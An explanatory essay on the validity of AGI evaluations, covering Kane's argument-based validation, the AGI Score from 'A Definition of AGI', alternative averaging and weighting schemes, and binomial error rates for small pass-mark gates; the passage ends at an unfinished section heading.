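# Can small test suites with model-graded answers support claims of artificial general intelligence?

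## How test answers become a claim about general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human ability, but more specific definitions vary. *Improving AGI Evaluation* (Hawkins, 2025) collects definitions based on reaching many goals in different settings, coping with new and ambiguous environments, learning from experience, and, more recently, replacing a person in any productive task. Researchers cannot observe such a property directly, so they test AI systems and draw inferences from the results. A test suite is a set of questions or tasks, called items. Each item has its own score, and the suite's builders draw one overall score or verdict from the set. Some readers take a suite's result as a sign of how near AGI is, others as proof that it has arrived.

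A hypothetical test suite has 200 items, 20 for each of ten abilities, including planning. A computer program scores half of the items by checking the answers against a key. The other half are open-ended. A language model, called an LLM-as-a-judge or model judge, marks those answers against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and a person reviews the marks. A system passes an ability if it gets at least 18 of the 20 items right. The rule that turns a score into a pass or fail is called a gate, and 18 is the pass mark. If a system passes all ten gates, the builders announce AGI.

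A claim of general intelligence goes far beyond any single test answer, and educational testing has a well-developed account of the steps between them. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, treated the interpretation of a test score as an argument, with the score as its premise and a statement or decision as its conclusion. His example is a college that uses an algebra test to place new students in either calculus or a remedial course. The argument holds only if calculus depends on algebra, the test measures the right algebra without much error, and the cutoff separates students who are ready from those who aren't. It also depends on assumptions that people rarely write down, such as that the remedial course works. Kane thought that the flaws in such arguments mostly lie in their assumptions, and that the hidden ones cause the most trouble.

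Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, describe the later form of Kane's account as four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. In the invented suite, scoring goes from an answer to an item score, generalization from item scores to an ability, extrapolation from ability on the test to ability in general, and decision from the score to the verdict. Kane offered these four as examples, according to *The interpretation-use argument*. *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments* (Crooks, Kane and Cohen, 1996) divides the same path into eight links, from how examiners administer the test to its effects on the people who take it.

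### One answer on its way to a verdict

In one planning item, the system under test must write a plan to empty a flooded school library in three days with six volunteers and one van. The rubric has five criteria: the plan must fit into three days, give every volunteer a job, use only the one van, move the wettest books first, and include a fallback in case the van breaks down. An answer that meets at least four criteria counts as right. The system writes a plan, the model judge finds that it meets four criteria, the human reviewer agrees, and the item score is 1.

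The scoring inference is that this 1 records what matters about the plan. If the plan sends the van over a bridge that the item describes as closed, it still scores 1, because no criterion covers bridges. Crooks and colleagues list several threats to scoring, including rubrics that miss important qualities and raters (markers, human or model) who favour one style of answer or who contradict each other and themselves. They also note that when examiners make criteria more objective so that raters agree more, they tend to leave out qualities that take judgement to assess. With machine marking, the design of the marking model needs evidence too. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) places that design under the scoring inference, beside the writing of rubrics and the training of raters, and warns that the whole argument fails if an early assumption lacks support. The human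 reviewer offers some protection, but less if she reads the judge's marks first and looks at the plan only when something seems odd.

Now suppose the system scores 1 on 18 of the 20 planning items. If xᵢ is the score on item i, the observed success rate is (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀)/20, here 0.9. The builders want to know the rate the system would reach over all the planning items they could have written under the same rules. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), which treats AI benchmarks as measuring instruments akin to psychological tests, gives three conditions that together justify inferring this rate from the observed one. The items must be independent of the system; for example, its developers must not have trained it on them. The items must also be independent draws from the same distribution. And there must be enough of them to give the precision the claim requires.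 Weaker versions of these conditions can suffice, but they usually require a larger sample.

The invented suite has trouble with at least two of these. Its builders made the items up around a table, and if seven of the twenty turn out to be variations on moving goods with too few vehicles, the suite holds less information than its item count suggests. Twenty is also a small number: a system whose true rate lies a little under 90% will sometimes reach 18 by luck, and one a little over will sometimes miss it. Kane noticed how ordinary language hides this step. People say that John got a 60 on the placement test and leave out the day, the room and the professor who marked it, as if none of these could have changed the score. "The system passed planning" likewise leaves out the prompt, the run and the judge. (The word "generalization" itself is a source of confusion here. In validity theory it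 concerns whether a result would hold in other test settings, whereas machine-learning researchers mostly use it for a property of the model, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains.)

Extrapolation is a bigger leap. Planning in general is a construct, an unobserved ability that the test is meant to measure. Crooks and colleagues distinguish between the assessed domain, which supplies the test items, and the target domain, which people have in mind when they interpret the score. Twenty written puzzles with every fact supplied could be a fair sample of such puzzles but still a skewed sample of planning, which often involves missing facts, colleagues who change their minds, and work that lasts for months. It is also easy to refer to a construct without noticing. Saying that a student is good at science, for example, attributes an ability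 to her, which takes more evidence than saying that she did very well on a series of laboratory reports.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that testing ten abilities instead of one broadens what a suite covers but doesn't show that the result holds beyond it. Reynolds starts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule that emeralds are green, but also fits a contrived rule under which emeralds first examined after a certain date will be blue. Similarly, passes in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fit the hypothesis that the system has general ability, but also the hypothesis that it does well only when the format is familiar, the task is short, the inputs stay fixed, and the material resembles its training data. The two hypotheses predict the same results on every item in the suite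 but different results on nearly everything outside it. Adding a thousand items of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the success rate but wouldn't show which hypothesis is right. Testing that requires changing the suspected condition, for example by using longer tasks or unfamiliar formats, and seeing whether the scores hold up.

The last step is to decide whether the system passes. A false pass is a pass by a system that lacks the ability, and a false fail is a fail by a system that has it. On a fixed set of items, raising the pass mark reduces false passes but increases false fails. Crooks and colleagues discuss the same trade-off in college admissions. They say that when places aren't scarce, a defensible cutoff depends on how many admitted students later fail and how many rejected students would have succeeded. A college can at least see how its admitted students do,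 but the builders of the invented suite can't count their false passes because there is no agreed independent sign of AGI to check against.

The rule for combining scores also matters. An average over the ten abilities would let a very high arithmetic score make up for a very low planning score. Reynolds calls this issue compensability and notes that such trade-offs are unacceptable wherever the intended use has a bottleneck. The all-ten rule prevents them between abilities, but within an ability it allows any two failures, however serious, including a plan that would drown a volunteer.

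Crooks and colleagues conclude that the weakest link limits the validity of the whole, and that extra work on the strong links gains nothing while the weak one stays weak. The temptation is to do that extra work anyway, since the links that yield to statistics are the easiest to study. Reynolds adds a difficulty that comes before this one: the links may not form a chain at all. He writes it as a non-composition principle, in which Warr(C) means that inference C has enough support for its declared use:

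Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not together imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁),

where C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference that runs C₁ first and C₂ after it. Imagine one study that finds a model judge in agreement with experts about short essays, and another that finds that people whose plans impress experts go on to run projects well. Both may be sound. Neither concerns this judge's marks on this system's plans, so the two don't add up to evidence that a pass in planning predicts well-run projects. Reynolds gives a commercial case. Vendors of legal-research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) on the strength of how the tools worked, by retrieving real documents, and Magesh and colleagues then measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

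### A reliable score can be invalid

Reliability is how consistent a score would be with other items, other raters or another run. Validity is how well the evidence supports an interpretation of the score. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes the US professional standards for testing, which tie validity to an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. By that definition, no test is valid in itself, and the same score can support one claim but not another.

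Suppose the builders rewrite the planning rubric so that an answer counts as right if it contains at least eight numbered steps. The judge counts steps without error. A second judge gives the same marks, so Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is 1, its maximum. Twenty new items produce the same result as the first twenty, and so does a rerun the next day. The score is almost perfectly reliable, but it mostly measures formatting rather than planning, because a system that pads empty plans to eight steps passes while one that solves each problem in five steps fails.

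Cook and Hatala give the example of the prostate-specific antigen test, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors have nonetheless largely stopped recommending it for screening, because readings are often high in men without cancer, follow-up leads to needless biopsies and anxiety, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient. The test remains useful for monitoring the disease in men already diagnosed and treated.

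Test developers have long paid more attention to reliability than to validity. Kane repeats the psychometricians Feldt and Brennan's explanation that reliability comes with rigorous mathematics and needs only the test data, whereas validity calls for judgement. Similarly, the builders of an AI suite can easily rerun the model that grades the answers and report that its grades are consistent, but finding out whether a pass means what they claim could take years.

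### Why builders accept small suites and model judges

Expert time limits open-ended testing. Someone who knows the field has to write and try out each item and its rubric, and then someone has to mark the answers. If an expert spends fifteen minutes on each of the invented suite's 100 open-ended answers, one run of one system takes 25 hours to mark. Ten systems with three runs each take 750 hours. In its advice on automated testing, *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, gives scale and consistency as the attractions of automatic grading. The same grader can quickly apply the same rubric to every system. Speed matters when developers release new models every few weeks, because careful human marking may finish after the developer has already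 replaced the system.

Suites of long tasks tend to have few items because each item is expensive. If a task takes a professional a week, each human comparison costs a week's wages, and each attempt by an AI system uses computing time as well. The Network recommends several attempts per item to measure how much a system's answers vary from run to run, and it tells evaluators to weigh the number of items and attempts against their budget.

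A system that has trained on a suite's contents can score higher than it would on unseen questions. Evaluators reduce that risk by keeping questions or answers private, but private items are expensive to maintain because someone has to write replacements if they leak. Keeping items private also prevents outsiders from checking whether the rubrics are any good.

These are all good reasons, but they don't make the inferences any safer. The Network itself warns that automatic grading steers evaluators towards what is easy to score automatically, at the expense of the ability they set out to measure. It asks them to check a model judge's grades against human grades on a representative sample, and says automated tests are often best used alongside manual methods.

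There is still a decent case for a rough test suite. Without a test, anyone can apply or withhold the label "AGI" at will. A builder who publishes the abilities tested, the pass mark and the marking procedure makes a claim that others can challenge. Kane likened an interpretation of test scores to a scientific conjecture, which its author puts forward so that others can try to refute it. By that standard, a crude test is better than a vague impression. Hawkins says that nobody has a perfect test for AGI, so researchers use small tests as signs that it is getting closer. He isn't satisfied with these tests because he thinks synthetic tasks based on intuitions about intelligence have a poor record in AI, and he would rather see systems prove themselves on real work.

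The defence has some historical support. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, funded early AI researchers who promised to solve problems such as translation within months or years and never came close. In the late 1980s the agency turned to shared, concrete prediction tasks, with public data for building systems and unseen data for scoring them, and this became the model for modern benchmarking. The tests were narrow, but they let the agency tell whether anyone was making progress. However, DARPA got that benefit by setting grand claims aside and asking for error rates on named tasks, whereas the builders of the invented suite report success rates on named tasks and still claim general intelligence.

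## The AGI Score: ten abilities, many pass marks, one percentage

The invented suite closely resembles a published one. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure progress towards this with a percentage, the AGI Score, where 100% means AGI. They argue that people keep changing the criteria for AGI as machines meet them, so nobody can say how far off it is. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%.

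The percentage is a tally of the points a system earns by passing many small tests, though it looks like a measurement of distance to AGI. The rules for passing differ a lot from one test to the next.

### Ten domains from the study of human intelligence

The suite follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the best-supported model of human intelligence. The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for using people's scores to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. Over a century of such work produced a hierarchy. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction, are at the bottom, and broad abilities, such as working memory, are in the middle. A general factor, g, is at the top and captures the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. Nearly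 all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this scheme.

The AGI Score adapts the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10% each. Equal weights favour breadth, but they also reflect uncertainty about reasoning. In people, the ability to reason about new problems predicts performance on other cognitive tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say this may not hold for AI systems, so they give reasoning no extra weight. There is a bigger dispute over whether human test theory applies to machines at all. The score excludes physical skills, and it excludes economic value because a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

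| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | letters, comprehension, composition, English usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning, adaptation | 0 | 7 |
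| Working memory | holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information between sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent recall, avoiding invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, writing, arithmetic, reaction times | 3 | 3 |
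| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because, according to the paper, it could process neither images nor sound. The rest came mostly from reasoning, mathematics and text. Long-term memory and speed didn't improve. The table covers only these two models, so it doesn't show how newer ones would score.

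### How a system earns its points

The domains divide into abilities, most of them worth between 1 and 4 points, and each ability has its own rule for awarding them. To earn the 2 points for common sense, a system must exceed 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and 80% on the commonsense part of ETHICS, a set of questions about moral judgements. There is no partial credit, so a system with 99% on ETHICS and 84% on PIQA earns no points for common sense.

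Hendrycks and colleagues score academic knowledge differently, using Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary-school students take for college credit and which examiners grade from 1 to 5. A 5 in one science earns 1 point, and 5s in two or more sciences earn the full 2. Social science requires any two subjects out of five, and history any two out of four. So a system that has mastered psychology and human geography but knows no economics gets the same social science score as one that has mastered all five subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues allow this because they want appreciable knowledge of a field, which doesn't require knowing every subject in it.

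For induction they use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and finds the missing piece. They hold two private sets of these, each in a verbal and a pictorial form, and compare the system's results with those of a human population. If p is the system's percentile, averaged over the two sets, each form earns points as follows:

- p below 50: 0 points
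- p from 50 up to but not including 90: 1 point
- p of 90 or more: 2 points

A system at the 89th percentile therefore earns the same number of points as one at the 50th, and half as many as one at the 90th. GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points for induction.

The sharpest cutoff is for hallucinations. A model gets all 4 points if its hallucination rate is below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with search tools switched off, and none otherwise. GPT-5 got 0, so its rate could be 6% or 60%. If a developer cut the rate from 60% to 6%, most users would notice, but the AGI Score wouldn't change.

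The suite scores visual perception in two steps. It lists five tasks, such as recognising objects and spotting what is wrong with a video clip, and gives a system 2 points for proficiency at one and 4 for all five. A system that can do four therefore scores no better than a system that can do one. Visual reasoning is all or nothing. A system must exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks, so one that rotates shapes and interprets charts perfectly but misreads clock faces gets 0 out of 2.

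Every pass mark loses some information, and with this many pass marks the losses can add up. If two systems differ by about one percentage point on every test, the better one could just clear the marks that the other just misses for hallucinations (4 points), visual reasoning (2), common sense (2) and the upper band on both forms of Raven's (2). Its AGI Score would then be 10 points higher.

The pass marks also imply different ideas of a well-educated adult. The speed tests only require matching the average well-educated adult. Speech transcription requires word error rates below 5.83% on clean recordings and 12.69% on harder ones, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as human-level. A 5 on an AP exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better of those who take it. Full marks on Raven's require the 90th percentile, and someone exactly at the median would earn only 2 of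 the 4 induction points. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every part of the test, and that a college degree alone would not be enough to reach it. They don't report giving the whole suite to a group of well-educated adults, so nobody knows what such adults would score. Most of the other marks are round numbers such as 80%, 85% and 90%, with no argument for choosing them, although exam boards have procedures for setting pass marks.

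### Necessary tests, sufficient tests and bare examples

A system must pass a necessary test to earn the points but may still not earn them, whereas passing a sufficient test guarantees them. Hendrycks and colleagues write in their discussion that they usually treat datasets as necessary but not sufficient. In their appendices, however, they label some tests as sufficient, including the AP exams, a score of 4 out of 6 on the essay prompts of the GRE (an American graduate admissions test), more than 95% on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, and 86% on the LogiQA 2.0 deduction questions. Together, tests with this label can earn 20 of the 100 points. Nearly all of them come with the condition "subject to memorization and robustness checks", but the paper sets no standard for those checks and doesn't report how GPT-4 or GPT-5 did on them.

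The label "necessary" appears less often. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe, requires at least 87.5% on one benchmark and 85.4% on another. The single point for planning requires 90% on both Natural Plan, which includes tasks such as arranging a trip around flights and appointments, and the BlocksWorld part of PlanBench. A system that passes both might still lack something planning requires, and the grader has to decide what that might be. The paper's planning example is a 14-day trip to three European cities. GPT-5 got the point, but that is weak evidence that it can plan in general, for much the same reasons as in the flooded library example.

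A sufficient test produces false passes if it is too easy or if a developer has trained on it. A necessary test can produce false fails if its answer key is faulty, because even a perfect system might not reach 90%.

By a count of the appendices, about half of the 100 points belong to abilities for which the paper names no published test with a numerical pass mark. These include all 10 points for long-term memory storage and all 10 for speed. For these abilities, the paper gives descriptions and sample questions, sometimes very few. In the only example for story recall, the system receives a new 3,000-word story and, after "48 hours' worth of experiences", answers questions about the plot and the characters. For voice, which is worth 3 points, the paper gives two sentences to speak and suggests having a conversation. Spatial scanning has a longer list of examples, including a maze, a *Where's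 Waldo?* picture and a map of a planet from the video game *Super Metroid*.

Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly warn that their examples aren't exhaustive and that a system can solve them all without having solved the task. A grader therefore has to invent more questions, but the paper doesn't say how many would be enough.

### Who marked the answers?

Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how many questions GPT-4 and GPT-5 answered, how many people marked the answers, whether two people ever marked the same answer, or how often they agreed. They give no margin of error for GPT-5's 57%. Some of those points come from computer-scored benchmarks, where agreement between markers hardly matters. Others depend on taste, including the 2 of 3 points GPT-5 earned for voice, which depends partly on whether its speech sounds "natural and not robotic", and the 2 of 3 it earned for generating images and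 short videos. If a second marker reversed five one-point decisions in the same direction, GPT-5 would score 52% or 62%.

"A Definition of AGI" defends the AGI Score as a collection of task specifications rather than a dataset or an automatic evaluation. A fixed dataset usually covers its target badly, and developers can train on it. A specification lasts longer because testers can use the best tests available at the time. The paper also argues that its descriptions are clear enough for people to grade AI systems themselves, publish their own estimates, and let others decide whether the grading is reasonable.

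The point about datasets is sound, because several of the named benchmarks are years old and a definition that depended on them alone would age quickly. But the flexibility makes scores harder to compare. If one laboratory tests working memory with lists of six words and another with lists of sixty, both can report 57% for systems with different abilities. Unless the older and newer systems are given the same questions, a rise from one year to the next could come from a better system or from easier questions.

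The definition does well by Kane's standard of a conjecture open to refutation, since anyone can read the appendices and object to a rule. The 57% does less well because, without the questions, answers and marks behind it, a sceptic can produce a rival estimate but can't find out where the two graders disagreed. For Raven's matrices, even a rival estimate requires different puzzles, because the original sets are private.

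### Passing without the ability and failing with it

One of the points for working memory goes to systems that can answer questions about a film after watching it. The examples include *Avengers: Infinity War*, *Wicked* and *Star Wars*. These films have been written about so widely that a model may know from plot summaries who took credit for levitating Nessarose in *Wicked* without having processed the film. A system that can't take in a film doesn't get the point, but the rules include no way to detect a system that accepts the film and then answers from what it has read. The paper's general advice on contamination is to rephrase questions or use similar ones, which wouldn't help much here because the plot stays the same. A tester could easily ask the questions first without the film and drop any that the system gets right, or choose a film that came out after the model's training ended.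 The specification allows both because the films are only examples, but it doesn't require either.

It is harder to decide what counts as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that hide weaknesses elsewhere. A model with a very large context window (the text it can take into account at once) can fit a whole project in that window and seem to remember it, although it will retain nothing in the next session. Looking facts up can hide how often a model would otherwise invent them. The suite therefore tests long-term memory in a new session and switches off external tools. Both models scored 0 for memory storage under these rules.

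But it isn't obvious where to stop. GPT-5 took the tests in its "Auto" mode, which lets it reason at length in writing before answering. This also uses a strength (producing text) to make up for a weakness (solving problems in one go), yet it counts as GPT-5's own reasoning. The authors object that long context windows are inefficient and use a lot of computing power, but the same is true of written reasoning. Their better objection, that a long context fails on tasks that take weeks, is a testable claim about performance.

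Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes an experiment to settle such cases. Testers would run a system with all its aids, then with the aids damaged (for example, with 30% of a database corrupted), and then with none. If the score falls by less than 20 percentage points at each step, and the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays roughly the same, the aid extends an ability the system already has. If the score collapses when the aid is removed, the aid substitutes for a missing ability. In a hypothetical example, two systems start at 80% on retrieval, but one falls to 45% and then 20%, while the other falls to 70% and then 65%.

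This is better than deciding by intuition, but it may be too harsh. A good mathematician might also drop by more than 30 points on long calculations without pen and paper, but few people would conclude that she can't do mathematics. Reynolds acknowledges that the cutoffs are illustrative, and the paper doesn't apply the test to any real system.

Reynolds also objects to testing each ability only once. A system might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% tomorrow in a fresh session, and the AGI Score would record the 70%. One proposed remedy is an index of durable learning. The tester teaches the system a set of items, records its score on each one immediately, and retests it after 24, 72 and 168 hours without tools or earlier context. The index is the average, over all items and delays, of

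min(1, delayed score / initial score).

If a system scores 0.8 on an item at first and then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the ratios to the first score are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and its index for that item is 0.5. The index would be more informative than a pass or fail on memory and would show gradual progress. Delay seems less important for other abilities. A model whose weights don't change between sessions should reason as well on Thursday as it did on Monday, unless its first score depended on something in Monday's conversation.

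False fails, in which a system with general intelligence falls short of the pass mark, get less attention. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors, but 10 points go to auditory processing and another 2 to auditory working memory. A deaf professor would lose most of these and could never reach 100%, though she plainly has general intelligence. The same goes for an AI system that matches her in everything else and has no microphone. They could reply that they define AGI by the versatility of a typical well-educated adult, who can hear. That is consistent, but it means that a score below 100% shows only that a system misses at least one part of this specification, not that it lacks general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

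### One profile, many totals

Suppose the GPT-5 profile is exactly right. Its scores, as percentages of each domain in the order of the table, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. They add up to 570, so the arithmetic mean is 57%. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is 0. The minimum is also 0. For GPT-4, the same three rules give 27%, 0 and 0.

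An average lets strong domains make up for weak ones. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage, and that would be functionally impaired by a form of "amnesia". They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They warn that the total could mislead, and recommend reporting the score for each domain alongside it. The warning is good, but it fits poorly with a suite that defines AGI by the total and an abstract that reports "57%".

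Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, takes the engine comparison further and replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of means. If sᵢ is the score in domain i and n is the number of domains, then

AGIₚ = [ (1/n) Σ max(sᵢ, ε)ᵖ ]^(1/p),

where ε is a tiny positive number that stands in for zero. When p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula needs a separate definition, which is the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. As p goes to minus infinity, only the lowest score matters. To avoid picking one value, Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1:

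AGI_AUC = ½ ∫₋₁¹ AGIₚ dp.

AUC stands for the area under the curve. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

Fourati quotes an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, but the current version of *A Definition of AGI* gives 57%, as do the detailed scores in Fourati's own appendix. The one-point difference hardly affects the argument, but the treatment of zero has a larger effect. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 by replacing a zero score with a very small positive one. With a true zero, the geometric mean would be 0. On the 57% profile, replacing zero with one millionth of the full scale gives about 15%, one millionth of a percentage point gives about 10%, and one whole percentage point gives 39%. None of these figures is very informative about GPT-5. The area measure varies less, at about 22% with a true zero and 23% when zero is replaced with one millionth of the full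 scale.

A single zero still dominates the area measure. With a true zero in any domain, every mean from p = −1 to p = 0 is 0, so half the range contributes nothing. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and no memory storage would get 90% by the arithmetic mean and about 36% by area. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. On the 57% profile, that change would raise the arithmetic mean to 60% and the area measure from 23% to about 54%. An increase that large could be right if memory is a bottleneck for everything else, but if the zero is partly a product of the testing rules, the area measure magnifies their effect.

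Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where different versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These matches are weak evidence because a benchmark's builders choose how hard to make it, so its percentages aren't on the same scale as an average of ten domains. When Fourati applies the measure to 17 other benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 67% by area but only 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 alone.

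A stronger argument for stricter averaging is that abilities depend on one another. Fourati cites research in which limits on children's working memory and processing speed constrained their reasoning. That supports some penalty for imbalance, at least in people, but it doesn't establish which formula or range for p to use. Strict rules can also hide progress. The minimum gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score despite 30 points of progress between them. None of these means can reach 100% unless every domain does, so the choice of average doesn't affect whether a system passes the suite's own test for AGI. It affects only what a partial score means, and Fourati argues that a system with a bottleneck in an essential ability hasn't achieved any particular fraction of AGI.

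Weights raise a similar problem. Reynolds calls equal weighting "a strong claim that all abilities matter equally" and suggests giving more weight to abilities that are more central to intelligence. Each weight would combine two ingredients:

wᵢ = λgᵢ + (1 − λ)sᵢ, with λ between 0.6 and 0.9.

Here gᵢ reflects how strongly ability i correlates with the general factor in human data, and sᵢ reflects a judgement about how much other abilities depend on it. Each set of numbers adds up to 1. Reynolds gives an illustrative set of weights: 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed.

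These weights conflict with part of the argument for them. The objection to equal weights starts with the example of a system that can't retain anything new, which Reynolds says is missing something "constitutive" of intelligence. Yet the proposed weight for memory storage is lower than both the original 10% and the weight for hearing. GPT-5's score therefore rises from 57% to about 64%.

Reynolds recommends publishing a range of scores to show how much λ matters, and gives a sample sentence with 58% for equal weights and 52–61% for the new weights. The 58% matches Fourati's figure for GPT-5, but Reynolds doesn't name a model or show a calculation. Readers can't reproduce the range either, because the paper lists only the combined weights and not their two components. The sentence is therefore an example of how to report a result rather than a finding about GPT-5.

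| Rule for combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Reynolds's illustrative weights | 30% | 64% |
| Fourati's area measure, as published | 7% | 24% |
| Geometric mean with a true zero | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |

The original weights are equal across the ten domains, but some abilities count in several domains. A system that handles no images loses 10 points for visual processing, 4 for visual working memory and 2 for the pictorial form of Raven's, so vision is worth at least 16% of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap and that other weights would be reasonable. If each domain could have any weight from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's score could range from 43.5% to 70.5%. But GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights can put it behind.

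## Few items: a gate of 18 out of 20, and METR's longest tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues give no margin of error for GPT-5's 57%, so readers can't tell how much of the score is luck. A system that gets 18 out of 20 items right might, with the same ability, have got 16 or all 20 right on another 20 items of the same kind. The effect of luck depends largely on the number of items, and for a simple pass mark readers can calculate it exactly.

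### One gate, then ten

The invented suite passes a system on planning if it gets at least 18 of 20 items right. Let p be the system's true success rate over all the planning items the builders could have written. If the items are independent draws and the marker makes no mistakes, the chance of exactly k right answers out of n is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

For a system with p = 0.8, this gives 13.7% for 18 right answers, 5.8% for 19 and 1.2% for 20. The system therefore passes about 21% of the time, although its true rate is 80% and the gate requires 90%. The table shows the same calculation for other systems, as well as for ten such gates in a row and for a single gate with ten times as many items.

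| True success rate | Passes one gate (18 of 20) | Passes all ten gates | Passes a longer gate (180 of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4% | almost never | almost never |
| 80% | 21% | 1 time in 7 million | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 68% | 2% | 56% |
| 95% | 92% | 46% | over 99% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The figures in the column for ten gates hold if the system has the same true success rate in every ability and its results on different gates are independent. Under those assumptions, a system that gets 95% of items right has only a 46% chance of passing all ten gates and qualifying as AGI. If the results are positively correlated, for example because one bad software setting spoils all ten tests at once, that chance is higher than 46% but never higher than the 92% for a single gate.

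Ten gates protect well against false passes if the system is mediocre at everything, but much less if it has one gap. A system with a true success rate of 99% in nine abilities and 80% in planning passes all ten gates about 20% of the time, almost as often as it passes the planning gate alone. That is the worrying case for a claim of general intelligence, since the builders tested ten abilities in order to find gaps.

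### Margins of error near the top of the scale

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced a score. For 18 out of 20, the exact 95% interval is about 68% to 99%. A system at the lower end would score 18 or more only 2.5% of the time, and a system at the upper end would score 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Even a perfect 20 out of 20 gives an interval of about 83% to 100%, and a system with a true rate of 90% gets a perfect score about one time in eight.

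Many evaluators use a simpler formula, which takes the observed rate r and adds and subtracts

1.96 √( r(1 − r) / n ).

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve. With 20 items and a true rate near 100%, the distribution of scores is lopsided, because a score can fall far below the true rate but can hardly rise above it. For 18 out of 20, the formula gives an interval of 77% to 103%. For 20 out of 20, it gives 100% plus or minus zero, which is worse because it looks like certainty. A system with a true rate of 95% gets all 20 right 36% of the time, and the interval then excludes the true rate. For this system, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer and colleagues, 2025) warns against the formula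 for this reason and recommends methods that work for small samples.

A gate of 18 out of 20 doesn't reliably distinguish a system that answers 80% of items correctly from one that answers 90% correctly. The weaker system passes 21% of the time, and the stronger one fails 32% of the time. With 150 items and a pass mark of 129, both error rates drop below 5%. Testing ten abilities would then take 1,500 items. If experts spent fifteen minutes on each answer in the open-ended half, marking one run would take almost 190 hours, compared with 25 hours at 20 items per ability.

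Comparing two systems directly takes more items. If each system answers different questions, about 200 items per system give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer can be enough if both answer the same questions, because a hard item is then hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing systems item by item for that reason. But adding items doesn't help much when a system's true rate is exactly at the pass mark. In the last column of the table, the 90% system still has a near-even chance (56%) of passing with 200 items.

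### Similar items and repeated runs

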